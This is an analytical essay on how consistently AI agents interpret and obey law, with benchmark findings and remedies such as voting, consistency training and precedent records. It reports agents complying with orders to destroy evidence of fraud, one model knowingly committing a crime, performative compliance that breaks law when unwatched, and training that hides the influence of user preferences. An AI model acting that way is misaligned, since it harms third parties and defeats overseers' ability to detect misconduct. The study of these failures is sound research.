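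People also act under uncertain law. A company may claim a tax deduction that a court later rejects, and nobody concludes that tax law failed to restrain the company. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should sometimes be able to act in ways that may turn out to be unlawful, partly because it can be hard to predict how a law will apply. A fair standard is therefore to expect agents to act roughly as a careful person would. But a careful person who is unsure can wait, seek advice or stay well within the law. That person will also usually remember refusing the same request an hour earlier, whereas an agent that starts each task afresh may not.

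Holt, the user, writes the instructions and so chooses the wording, the order of the facts and the documents that the agent sees. Rivera has the most to lose but writes none of the instructions. Holt can mention wanting Rivera gone. If the agent refuses, Holt can object, which is enough to make some models give way, or try again.

Holt doesn't control the server load, which can change an answer, or the developer's hidden instructions, which shape every reply. Holt would also keep some power even if the agent read the law perfectly consistently. If Holt falsely claims to have a court order, the agent may cancel the code because it has the wrong facts, and a human assistant might do the same.

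How much unstable interpretation weakens the law's hold on an agent depends on how clear the law is. If a statute plainly forbids an act and the agent permits it in one run out of ten, the law restrains the agent less than its text suggests. Rivera's lease is unclear about piano lessons, so an agent that sometimes finds for Holt and sometimes for Rivera hasn't weakened a clear prohibition, but Rivera can't foresee what the agent will do.

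### Ten checks in one task

A long task gives an unstable reading many chances to cause harm. Suppose an agent checks the law ten times during a task, and each check has a 10% chance of wrongly permitting an act. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrong permission is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The 10% has to be the share of all checks in which the agent wrongly permits an illegal act. If the agent instead wrongly permits 10% of illegal acts, and only one in 20 of the acts it checks is illegal, the rate is 0.5% per check and the chance of at least one such error in ten checks is about 5%.

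Errors within a task are often correlated. A misleading first instruction can distort every later check, and once an agent has called the lessons a business, it will probably treat that as settled for the rest of the task. The table compares independent errors with two kinds of correlated errors. In the middle row, a shared cause makes all ten checks fail in 5% of tasks, and in the remaining tasks each check fails independently about 5.3% of the time. The overall error rate per check is 10% in every row.

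| Errors in the ten checks | At least one wrong permission | All ten wrong | Average number of wrong permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | almost never | 1 |
| Partly shared | 45% | 5% | 1 |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% | 1 |

When an agent's errors are correlated, it is more likely to finish a task without wrongly permitting anything, but the average number of wrong permissions doesn't fall. They are concentrated in fewer tasks. Ten minor infringements spread over ten customers may be easier to put right than ten against one customer. But if one wrong permission is enough to cause a catastrophe, correlated errors are better because fewer tasks contain any.

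Easy questions also change the result. If nine of the ten checks are so easy that each fails only 0.1% of the time, and one hard check fails 10% of the time, the total is

1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.9 ≈ 11%,

and nearly all of the risk comes from the hard check.

A user who requests the same illegal act ten times from an agent that refuses it 90% of the time also has a 65% chance of getting the agent to comply at least once, if the attempts are independent. If the agent always gave the same answer to the same text, repeating the request would not help, although rewording it might.

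Making agents refuse whenever there is doubt creates its own problem, because wrongful refusals add up too. An agent that wrongly blocks one lawful step in ten will complete only 35% of lawful ten-step tasks without interruption.

### What tests of agents have found

A few recent tests put agents in situations where they could break the law. The tests differ in whether they repeat the task, reword it or do both.

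For *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 ordinary requests to agents working for organizations in the EU, in areas such as data protection and consumer protection. Each request could be carried out legally or illegally, and none asked the agent to break the law. They reworded these to make 600 versions in total and ran each one ten times. Software checked whether the agent's first use of a tool included an unlawful setting.

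The share of lawful runs ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding the text of the relevant EU law to Gemini's instructions made little difference. These rates are hard to interpret because many of the settings were yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so an agent that ignored the law could still have acted lawfully fairly often. The models are also outdated.

The main results are averages, so they don't show how often rewording a request changed an agent's conduct. But the researchers published two margins of error for each model, one treating all 600 requests as independent and one grouping related requests together. If there is one group for each of the 60 original requests, the difference between the two margins implies a correlation of 0.57 to 0.90 between rewordings of the same request for every model except Gemini, whose two margins are identical. Rewordings therefore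 tended to produce similar rates of lawful conduct. Some of the remaining difference is probably noise, since each version was run only ten times.

Rewording the requests had a more obvious effect on whether agents did the task. In the worst category, agents used the necessary tool in only about 30% of runs, and Lichkovski and colleagues had to discard the rest. They suspect prompt sensitivity, but they also say the rewording lowered the quality of the requests.

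Repeating an identical scenario can reveal instability even when the law is clear. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested each model ten times on one scenario, in which a chief executive tells an agent to destroy evidence of fraud and violent crime. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Grok-4 obeyed in five runs and refused in five. In two runs, it suppressed the evidence of fraud but kept the evidence of violence.

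Vague law can't explain Grok-4's split, and unstable interpretation may not either. Nova 2 sometimes wrote that it was committing a crime and went ahead anyway, so an agent can understand the law and still break it, which steadier interpretation would not prevent. Ten runs are also a small sample, since even ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a long-run obedience rate as high as 26%.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested the user's influence more directly. Eleven models, the newest from December 2025, chose from 200 photographs for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half the photographs were free to use and half were under copyright. The researchers matched the two halves for subject and quality, so an agent had to open each file's description to learn its legal status. The request came in four versions. One was neutral, one reminded the agent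 to respect intellectual property, one stressed urgency, and one combined urgency with a statement that the user wasn't worried about licenses.

The law was the same in all four versions, because a user's indifference to a license doesn't remove the need for one. But a reminder about intellectual property reduced violations, while time pressure and certain user preferences increased them among models with downloadable weights. When users dismissed copyright concerns, those models behaved very differently from closed models. This supports the premise that users can loosen a legal constraint on at least some agents by changing how they ask.

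People's conduct also depended on the request. Human participants and agents infringed copyright at similar rates when the request was neutral, but when both were told to respect intellectual property, people infringed much less often than agents. The agents therefore seem less responsive to a legal instruction than people, rather than more easily swayed.

A violation in this test may also have little to do with interpretation. The legal question is easy once an agent has opened a file marked with a 2025 copyright notice, and the researchers excluded situations where a fair-use defense was plausible. An agent that never opens the file has been careless, and a reminder may work by making it check the file.

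*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a test that examines an agent's whole record of actions in situations where finishing the task conflicts with the rules. The test could catch an agent that breaks the law to reach a result that looks lawful. It could also help identify why a violation happened, since the record may show whether the agent looked for the rule, misread it or ignored it.

*EU-Agent-Bench*, *Copyright-Bench* and the evidence-destruction test all need a clear right answer for scoring, so they leave out questions that divide judges. The evidence about agents therefore mostly concerns clear law, while the best evidence of unstable interpretation comes from hard questions that models only had to answer, without acting on them.

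### Is law a steadier target than values?

Some critics doubt that law is as stable a guide as the proposal for law-following AI assumes, even for an agent that reads it perfectly. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that law can lag behind social change, reflect the biases of dominant groups and conflict between countries. One legal system may require an agent working across borders to do what another forbids. Treating law as a stable stand-in for society's values hides these problems.

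Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. Suppose a statute forbids landlords to "change the locks" without a court order. An agent that follows only the letter could leave the lock alone and cancel Rivera's door code. To see why this is wrong, the agent has to work out that the statute exists to keep tenants housed until a court rules. But working out a rule's purpose takes the kind of moral and social judgment that the advocates of law-following hoped to rely on less.

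Kolt and colleagues reply that ambiguity affects every rule written in ordinary language, including the instructions companies now give their models. Law at least has precedents, methods of interpretation and courts to resolve ambiguity. This is a good answer to the claim that law is unusually vague, but it helps less with the delay before a court rules. A court may take two years to decide whether piano lessons are a business, and agents may act on the question thousands of times in the meantime. After the ruling, the agents still have to interpret it consistently.

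A court ruling can also have too much effect. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could change the behavior of every law-following agent at once, spreading that judge's mistakes much further than usual. They suggest having randomly chosen panels of judges hear disputes about the law governing these agents.

The comments on an early online version of the proposal, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, already contained much of this disagreement. The proposal's defender argued that it covered only a defined set of laws, and that most people would rather live among agents that obey the law than ones that ignore it. A critic answered that the real alternative was to directly encode what people want from AI.

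Unstable interpretation weakens the claim that law gives AI agents a clear and predictable constraint, but it doesn't show that values would give them a clearer one. There is no obvious reason why a model that interprets "business" inconsistently would interpret "fairness" more consistently. An experiment could compare the two by giving the same agents the same situations under a statute and under a moral principle, and measuring how often the verdicts change under each.

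Hernandez Delgado worries more about *performative compliance*, in which an agent obeys the law during testing and breaks it once oversight weakens. Random variation would make this harder to detect. If an agent breaks the law in three runs out of 1,000, an evaluator can't easily tell whether it erred by chance or responded to a sign that nobody was watching.

### Users, third parties and liability

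*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup founder who assigns market research, a product prototype and an investor pitch to three unsupervised AI agents. One may breach websites' terms of service, another may infringe patents, and the third may mislead investors with overly optimistic forecasts. If the agents' legal judgments vary from run to run, the founder can't plan around their refusals or treat their approval of an action as legal advice.

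An agent can also treat users unequally when it refuses requests. The Lawfare proceedings describe an agent that has learned from crime statistics to associate men with violence, and so refuses a man a request that it would grant to a woman. An agent designed to obey the law could break discrimination law this way.

Third parties are worse off than users because they don't take part in the conversation. Rivera can't respond to Holt's prompt without seeing it. A court would hear Rivera before deciding, but Rivera may learn of the agent's decision only when the door code stops working. A published law and a promise that the agent follows it give Rivera little protection if the outcome also depends on how Holt phrased the request.

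Unstable interpretation also makes it harder to decide who should pay when an agent breaks the law. As Kolt notes, AI agents have no legal personhood, and it is hard to hold a founder liable for what autonomous agents do. Suppose Holt's agent unlawfully lets Rivera's flat to someone else, and rerunning the same prompt 20 times produces 18 refusals. Holt could argue that a normally cautious agent made a freak error, while Rivera could argue that the developer sold a product that fails 10% of the time.

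The rerun can't show whether Holt asked once or kept trying until the agent agreed, so a court would need the record of every attempt. Someone who sends a single plain request is much less to blame than someone who tries 20 wordings, even if both end with the same prompt.

Insurers also have difficulty pricing misreadings of the law that every copy of a model shares. Some participants in the workshop that Lawfare reports on doubted that liability would make agents safer, since it works through insurance only if insurers can price or reduce the risk. Independent errors are fairly easy to price once their rate has been measured. If each of 10,000 tasks has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 100 will, and the total will usually fall between 80 and 120. But a shared misreading could cause no claims for years and then thousands after one software update.

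Lawsuits and insurance help least when a government runs the agent, because immunity may leave the injured person with no one to sue. For such uses, O'Keefe and colleagues favor requiring proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it. That proof is hard to define for an unstable agent, which may refuse an illegal order throughout the test and then accept it on the next run or under different wording. Whoever approves the agent would have to decide how often it may wrongly permit each kind of act, and across what range of instructions that limit must hold.

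## What makes a model's legal conclusions more stable?

A remedy for one kind of instability often doesn't reduce another. If an operator runs Rivera's case 11 times and adopts the majority verdict, the outcome depends less on chance, but any bias toward whoever is asking remains. The table lists remedies for the main sources of instability and the kind of task that most of the evidence comes from.

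| Source of instability | Remedies | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Reproducible serving, majority voting | Law school admission questions, grading of answers |
| Wording and order | Averaging over versions, splitting the question | Arithmetic and indirect legal evidence |
| Vague rules | Prescribed methods of reading, rewriting the rule | Rules for chatbots |
| Pressure from the user | Consistency training, counterfactual prompts, longer reasoning | General knowledge and debate questions |
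| Mistakes in applying precise rules | Formal encoding | Filing deadlines, EU legislation |
| No memory of earlier answers | A record of past rulings | Refund and insurance claims |

### Taking a vote

A server that always adds numbers in the same order, as Thinking Machines proposed, gives the same answer whenever it receives the same text. *CoRun* guarantees the same output regardless of what other requests the server is handling, but only while the hardware, software versions and number format stay the same, so a court that replaced its chips could get a different verdict on the same file. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), where models rated text, switching off random sampling made the ratings repeatable but less accurate.

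Majority voting keeps the randomness and averages it out. If a model gives its usual answer with probability p, and an operator takes an odd number n of independent runs, the usual answer wins the vote with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n+1)/2 to n.

| Share of single runs giving the usual answer | Wins with 3 votes | Wins with 11 votes | Wins with 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
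| 90% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 84% |

Majority voting over repeated runs helps least on the closest questions. With 11 votes, an answer the model gives in 70% of runs wins about 92% of the time, but one it gives in 55% of runs wins only 63% of the time. The 55% answer would need about 270 votes to win 95% of the time.

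A steadier answer is more accurate only if the model's usual answer tends to be right. *Rating Roulette* found that a majority of three runs matched human ratings better than a typical single run. But in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, voting over five answers left the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 unchanged on a 77-question test and corrected only two answers for Claude Opus 4. The strongest models usually repeated their few wrong answers in all five runs, so voting could not correct them.

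Majority voting can also discard the best run. If ten runs overlook clause 9 of Rivera's lease, which allows musical instruction, and one run notices it, that run should prevail. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) found something similar when it tested four ways of combining three models that graded legal answers. The best one used majority voting but let a red label from any single grader override the other two.

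Voting does not remove bias and can increase it. Suppose Holt wins 60% of single runs against Rivera and 75% against Kowalski when only the opponent's name differs. If a majority vote of 11 runs decides the case, Holt wins 75% of the time against Rivera and 97% against Kowalski, so the gap grows from 15 percentage points to about 21.

### Three approvals before an agent acts

An agent can use a stricter rule than majority vote and act only if three separate checks all find the action lawful. If each check wrongly permits an unlawful act 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three will permit it only 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. But if each check approves a lawful act 90% of the time, the rule blocks 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of lawful acts. An agent would complete only 4% of lawful ten-step tasks without interruption, compared with 35% with a single check.

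Requiring two approvals out of three is a compromise that permits 2.8% of unlawful acts and blocks 2.8% of lawful ones, so the agent completes 75% of lawful ten-step tasks. Holt's agent could require three approvals before cancelling a door code, which might leave Rivera homeless, and only one before sending a rent reminder.

These figures assume that the checks' errors are independent. Suppose the overall error rate is still 10%, but half of it comes from a shared cause that misleads every check, such as Holt's false claim to have a court order. All three checks then wrongly approve about 5% of the time, which is 50 times the rate for independent errors. Running the same prompt on the same model again does little to reduce shared errors. It would probably help more to run one check on a different model, and to give another check the lease and the planned action but not Holt's message.

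### Averaging over wordings and orders

If a model favors the side presented last, the operator can put Holt's argument last in half the runs and Rivera's last in the other half. Suppose Holt wins 75% of runs when Holt's argument is last and 55% when it is first. Holt's average is 65%, and neither party gains from filing second. Telling the model to be impartial is easier, but none of the instructions that Bessis and colleagues tried removed the effect of evidence order.

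An operator can also accept a verdict only if the same side wins in both orders, and send the other cases to a person. In the two-advocate trials, this would have sent 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts for review. Some of those verdicts changed by chance, so the operator should first run each order several times and take a vote.

When varying the wording, someone has to write the paraphrases before seeing any answers, and a lawyer has to remove any that change the question. The set should contain equal numbers of positive and negative versions, so that a model that answers "yes" to everything produces a tie, which reveals the problem. The insurance experiment had nine versions, so it could not have produced a tie.

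Averaging can't remove an influence that all the versions share. All nine versions of the dispute about the leaking bathtub opened the same way, so a vote across them would have kept whatever effect that opening had. Whoever chooses the paraphrases can also influence the result, so an opposing party should be able to see the full list.

### Splitting the question into elements

An operator can replace the question of who should win with three narrower ones: whether the lessons are a business, whether Rivera gives them in the flat, and whether Holt gave up the right to object by knowing about them when signing the lease. If 20 runs agree on the second and third questions but split 12 to 8 on the first, a lawyer can focus on whether the lessons are a business.

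The National Law Review article on the 12,000-run study recommends splitting complex tasks into simpler ones and predicts that this will significantly improve consistency. The evidence is indirect. The models were more consistent on simple tasks than on complex ones, but the study did not test whether splitting a complex task improved consistency. Separate questions can also produce answers that are inconsistent with one another, as GPT-5.4's were on the linked deadline questions in *Time as Structure*.

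Voting on elements can even reverse the result. Suppose three runs answer as follows.

| Run | Are the lessons a business? | Did Holt keep the right to object? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Holt |
| 2 | Yes | No | Rivera |
| 3 | No | Yes | Rivera |

Rivera wins two of the three runs. But the answer to each question is also "yes" in a majority of runs, and two yeses mean that Holt wins. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, and it can affect a panel of human judges too. The operator has to decide before the first run whether to count the verdicts or the answers to each question, because someone who has already seen the results could pick the method that gives the winner they prefer.

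### Telling every model to read the rule the same way

Some disagreement comes from the rule itself. Legal systems address this by prescribing how to interpret a rule or by rewriting it, and He et al. tested both remedies.

Their rules came from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, reworded as 56 commands such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Their scenarios were real conversations between people and chatbots. A model read the rule, the user's message and the chatbot's response, then answered yes or no when asked whether the response complied. The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, which on a panel of five is 0.72 for one dissenter and 0.97 for a three-to-two split.

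The panel consisted of five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In a first test on 1,000 scenarios, the models disagreed about 20 of the 56 rules more than half the time. They disagreed about two of these rules, on equality and on acting solely for humanity's benefit, in more than 85% of scenarios.

For the first remedy, He and colleagues took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 scenarios. They told all five models to use the same method of interpretation, and repeated this for each of 12 methods. One was a narrow reading based on the text, and another was a broad reading based on purpose. The other ten came from canons of interpretation, the rules of thumb that courts use, such as presuming that a word has the same meaning throughout a document.

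For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no prescribed method. But no single method worked for every rule. Most of the 12 methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only the canon that presumes every word adds something removed more disagreement than it created. An operator could hardly have predicted that.

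Prescribing a method of interpretation also affects who wins. Without a prescribed method, the models tended to read rules broadly, and switching between the narrow and broad methods changed many verdicts. Rivera may stay if Holt's agent has to read "business" narrowly, but may have to leave if the agent has to read it broadly. Either instruction could make the agent more consistent, but somebody with authority over the lease or the law should choose between them.

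### Rewriting the rule

For the second remedy, He and colleagues replaced the panel with one model, Qwen2.5-32B. They prompted it with each of the 12 methods in turn and treated the results as 12 interpreters. They then picked the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most and had a smaller model rewrite those rules in two ways.

In the simpler procedure, the researchers gave the small model three difficult scenarios and had it propose ten new versions of the rule. They kept the version with the least disagreement and repeated the process until the rule stopped improving. In the other procedure, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reducing disagreement and for staying close to the original text.

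The table shows average disagreement on 5,000 scenarios not used in the rewriting. It covers the best revisions that most human reviewers thought kept the original meaning, and it abridges some rules.

| Original rule: "Your response must..." | Revised rule: "Your response must..." | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty | not promote or condone torture, slavery, cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
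| respect everyone's privacy, reputation, property rights | not infringe upon anyone's privacy, reputation, property rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression, religion | not contain any content that violates freedom of thought, expression, religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
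| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These small edits reduced disagreement by 72% to 95%. However, the first three also weaken the rule, which is easier to apply partly because it no longer requires active opposition to torture. A bread recipe clearly satisfies the revised rule because it does not promote torture, but interpreters can reasonably disagree about whether it "discourages and opposes" torture.

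The last two revisions are harder to explain. A bread recipe doesn't obviously prioritize reducing global risks, so perhaps the interpreters agreed that most responses broke the new rule. Entropy is zero whether every response satisfies a rule or every response breaks it, so it can't be used to check this explanation.

Seven people checked whether the revisions had kept the original meaning, and the reinforcement-learning versions preserved it much better than the prompted ones. One prompted revision turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", because the model had tailored the rule to the example scenarios it was shown. A person therefore has to approve any rewritten rule.

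He and colleagues did not test statutes or contracts, and they had the models answer without giving reasons. Also, only people who may change the rule can use the remedy. Holt and the next tenant could replace "carries on a business" with "receives paying customers in the flat", which covers piano pupils but not the novelist. A court hearing Rivera's case can't reword the rule, and neither can Holt's agent.

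### Does agreement show a better reading?

Agreement can be good evidence when the interpreters reach their views independently. Suppose each of five models is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and we consider both answers equally likely before asking. If all five agree and their errors are independent, the odds in favor of their answer are (0.7/0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. If they all make the same errors, the probability stays at 70% because the other four answers add no information to the first.

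Real models fall somewhere in between. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often models make the same errors when they grade outputs. In a group of ten, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions this is worth gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

The most accurate models were more alike in their errors, which had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, even when different companies had built them. By the same formula, ten such models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Of the combinations tested, panels that mixed frontier and open models had the largest effective size and the most accurate majority votes. An operator who builds a panel from only the three best models may therefore pay for three judgments that are nearly the same.

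The 12 interpreters in the rewriting experiment were even less independent, because they were one model given different instructions. Their agreement shows that this model's readings vary less with the new wording. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a reading matches what the rule's author intended. Showing such a match would require an outside standard, such as later court decisions or a negotiated term the researchers had hidden from the models.

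### Training a model to ignore the user's preference

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) compares two versions. In the first, the model answers a question without the cue, and the researchers train it to give the same answer when the user adds a preference for a wrong option. In the second, they train the model so that its activations (the numbers it computes internally) on the prompt with the cue match those on the prompt without it.

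On general knowledge questions, the first version raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the user's wrong answer from 86.0% to 89.2%. For Gemma 3 27B, which had more room to improve, the rate rose from 67.8% to 79.5%. The second version raised Gemma's rate by about as much but barely changed Gemini's.

The model supplies its own training answers, so nobody needs to know the correct ones. That would be useful for hard cases, but a model that wrongly finds against tenants on neutral prompts will learn to make the same error when a tenant is asking. The source of the answers also matters. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from a much older model, it became more sycophantic and its accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

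*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a more troubling side effect. In two open models, standard consistency training made the models less likely to acknowledge the user's preference when it still changed their answer. The training teaches a model to reproduce its answer to a clean prompt, which contains no user preference, so the model also learns not to mention the preference. This would make it harder for a lawyer to detect such influence by reading the model's reasons.

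Their alternative, *rate matching*, rewards only the outcome. Suppose a model picks the user's preferred answer 40% of the time when it knows the preference and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Each response to the altered prompt earns

reward = −(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40),

where T is 1 if the response follows the user and 0 if it doesn't. Following the user earns −0.21 and not following earns +0.14, whatever the explanation. As the two rates converge, the reward shrinks to zero.

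Rate matching reduced sycophancy on kinds of cue not used in training as much as the standard method did in one model, and more in the other. It did not make either model hide those cues, but it made one model less open about the cue it had trained on. The method also takes much more computation per question, since it used 128 responses to each version of every prompt.

Neither team tested legal questions. Rate matching looks well suited to them, because a developer could require Holt to win equally often whether the landlord or the tenant is asking, without deciding who should win. But it would not make the runs agree with one another, since a model that finds for Holt 60% of the time whoever asks would meet the requirement.

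### Imagining the opposite user

A user who can't retrain a model can try a better prompt. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure sycophancy by asking the same question with opposite hints, such as "It is certainly the case" and "It is certainly not the case". Their score is

S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when the hint favors yes / share when it favors no).

If a model answers yes to 80% of questions with the first hint and 40% with the second, S is log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30. A score of 0 means that the hints have no overall effect, and a negative score means that the model's answers tend to go against the user's hints. S can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, so it would work on split appeals.

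One remedy is a prompt, with ten worked examples, that takes the model through five steps. The model identifies what the user's wording suggests, considers what the answer would be under the opposite suggestion, consults general knowledge, gives the answer it would reach if it ignored the user, and then decides. On debate questions, this brought the score for leaning toward the user close to zero for most of the six models. With the most confident hints, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37, meaning it said yes more than twice as often when the user favored yes. Claude Haiku 4.5 already leaned against the user and moved further that way, to −0.37.

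Adding "Do not be sycophantic" to the prompt was unreliable and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. However, comparing this instruction with the five-step prompt isn't quite fair, because the plain instruction required a one-word answer, while the five-step prompt gave the model examples and room to reason. Some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning and not from imagining the opposite user. A fair control would let the model do five steps of ordinary analysis.

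In a check on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model still responded to facts for or against a claim when given the prompt. That matters in law, where a model should resist "I'm certain the lessons are a business" but respond to clause 9. The prompt has not been tested on this distinction in law, since none of the three sets of questions was legal.

Longer reasoning is another option, but it may make answers more accurate without making them more stable. In Lee's experiment on general knowledge, about 10% of Qwen3-4B's answers changed between right and wrong after an objection when its replies were short, and 24% when they were long, mostly because it corrected more of its mistakes. On a set of science questions, the model abandoned 3.6% of its right answers whether the limit on reply length was short or long, but the longer limit raised the share of wrong answers it corrected from 21.3% to 49.6%.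 Telling the model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

### Turning statutes into code

Formal encoding takes the application of the rule away from the language model. Lawyers and programmers translate a provision once into conditions that software can check. A model then extracts the facts of each case, and the software applies the conditions to them. For Rivera's lease, the code might be

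breach = business AND in the flat AND NOT waived.

If a model extracts the facts and a fixed procedure derives the conclusion from them, the same facts always give the same result, whatever the wording of the question, the order of the arguments or the user's wishes. But the model can extract different facts on different runs. If a case depends on five facts and the model extracts each one consistently 98% of the time, all five will be the same in only about 90% of runs. The deadline system in *Time as Structure* used this method and still got some of the day counts wrong.

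The translation can vary too, as it did between the models in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*. But encoding has an advantage over asking a model to decide each case, because lawyers can find the disagreement and settle it once, before anyone's claim depends on it.

Code works best for dates, amounts and lists of conditions. In the lease, "business" is an input that somebody still has to decide. A programmer could define it as more than four paying visitors a week, but the lease doesn't contain that number, so the programmer would be making a new rule. Hart's objection to fixing a word's meaning in advance applies at least as strongly to definitions in code as to any others.

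### Recording rulings and following them

Courts become more consistent by following their earlier decisions, and an operator can give a model a similar record. The system stores each dispute with its outcome. When a new dispute arrives, the system retrieves the most similar past disputes and puts them in the prompt with their outcomes.

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a record. The study paraphrased nine public policies, including the refund rules of the game store Steam and US tax penalty relief, and used 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Each request came with three past cases, which were near-copies of the request with a few details changed so that they clearly deserved approval or clearly deserved denial. The study also varied the decisions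 recorded for those cases, so that some contradicted the facts. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request.

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past cases deserved approval | Past cases deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decision in past cases from denied to approved raised approval by 42 percentage points on average. In one dispute, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its advertised co-op mode. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six runs when the three past cases were marked "deny" and in all six when they were marked "approve".

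A good lawyer would reproduce much of this pattern. This customer should get a refund if the company has given refunds to people with weaker claims, which fits the 73.6%, and should expect nothing if people with stronger claims got nothing, which fits the 5.6%. That reasoning doesn't apply to the middle row, because cases without a recorded decision set no standard, but the new request still did 26 points worse beside strong claims than beside weak ones. The effect was about as large on requests that human reviewers would approve as on those they would deny, so the model wasn't just correcting its mistakes.

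An accurate record of past cases can therefore change how strict a system is. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests without past cases, 44.1% when given correct approvals, and 28.7% when given correct denials. An operator who added a record to make decisions more uniform could deny more claims without changing the policy.

The record also had much less influence when the past cases were less similar. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing the recorded decision moved approval by 9 points instead of 43. Precedent should work roughly this way, but it means that a small collection of past rulings may have little influence on an unusual dispute.

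Errors in recorded decisions can spread to new ones. To limit this, Yao and colleagues had a model decide each past case again from its facts before showing it. When a quarter of the stored decisions were wrong, rechecking reduced the resulting distortion by an estimated 31% to 50%. This fell short of their 70% goal, partly because the checking model also made errors. In a further analysis that measured only the effect of the wrong records, rechecking removed most of it. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering also reduced the influence of recorded decisions, from 55 to 38 points on a set of invented policies.

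These were refund and claim policies rather than statutes, and the experiment measured how far a record moves decisions but didn't test whether repeated runs agree more often. Two systems for legal disputes show how a fuller record might work, although neither provides evidence on that agreement. *CyberJurors* (2026) takes online shopping disputes decided by 17 human jurors, uses a model to condense each one into a guideline, and compares new guidelines with old ones to keep the collection consistent. *VERDICT* (2026) links similar past cases that rest on the same statute and condenses them into short directives, each with a confidence score and its supporting cases.

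A record of past decisions settles only the questions it covers. As Caputo points out, past decisions may support several rules equally well, and a judge then has to choose between them by considering justice or policy. If Rivera loses the case about teaching six piano pupils at home, the ruling might apply to all paid work at home or only to work that brings in visitors. Storing the reasons as well as the outcome would leave fewer possible rules to choose from in the novelist's case.

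The operator must also decide when a ruling becomes binding. Caputo mentions a civil-law doctrine, *jurisprudence constante*, under which courts are bound only after a long series of similar decisions. Suppose a model's rulings on a new question are right 70% of the time. If the first ruling binds, the operator will settle 30% of such questions wrongly. Waiting for five independent rulings and adopting the majority view reduces that to 16%, but the first five tenants may get different results from the same lease.
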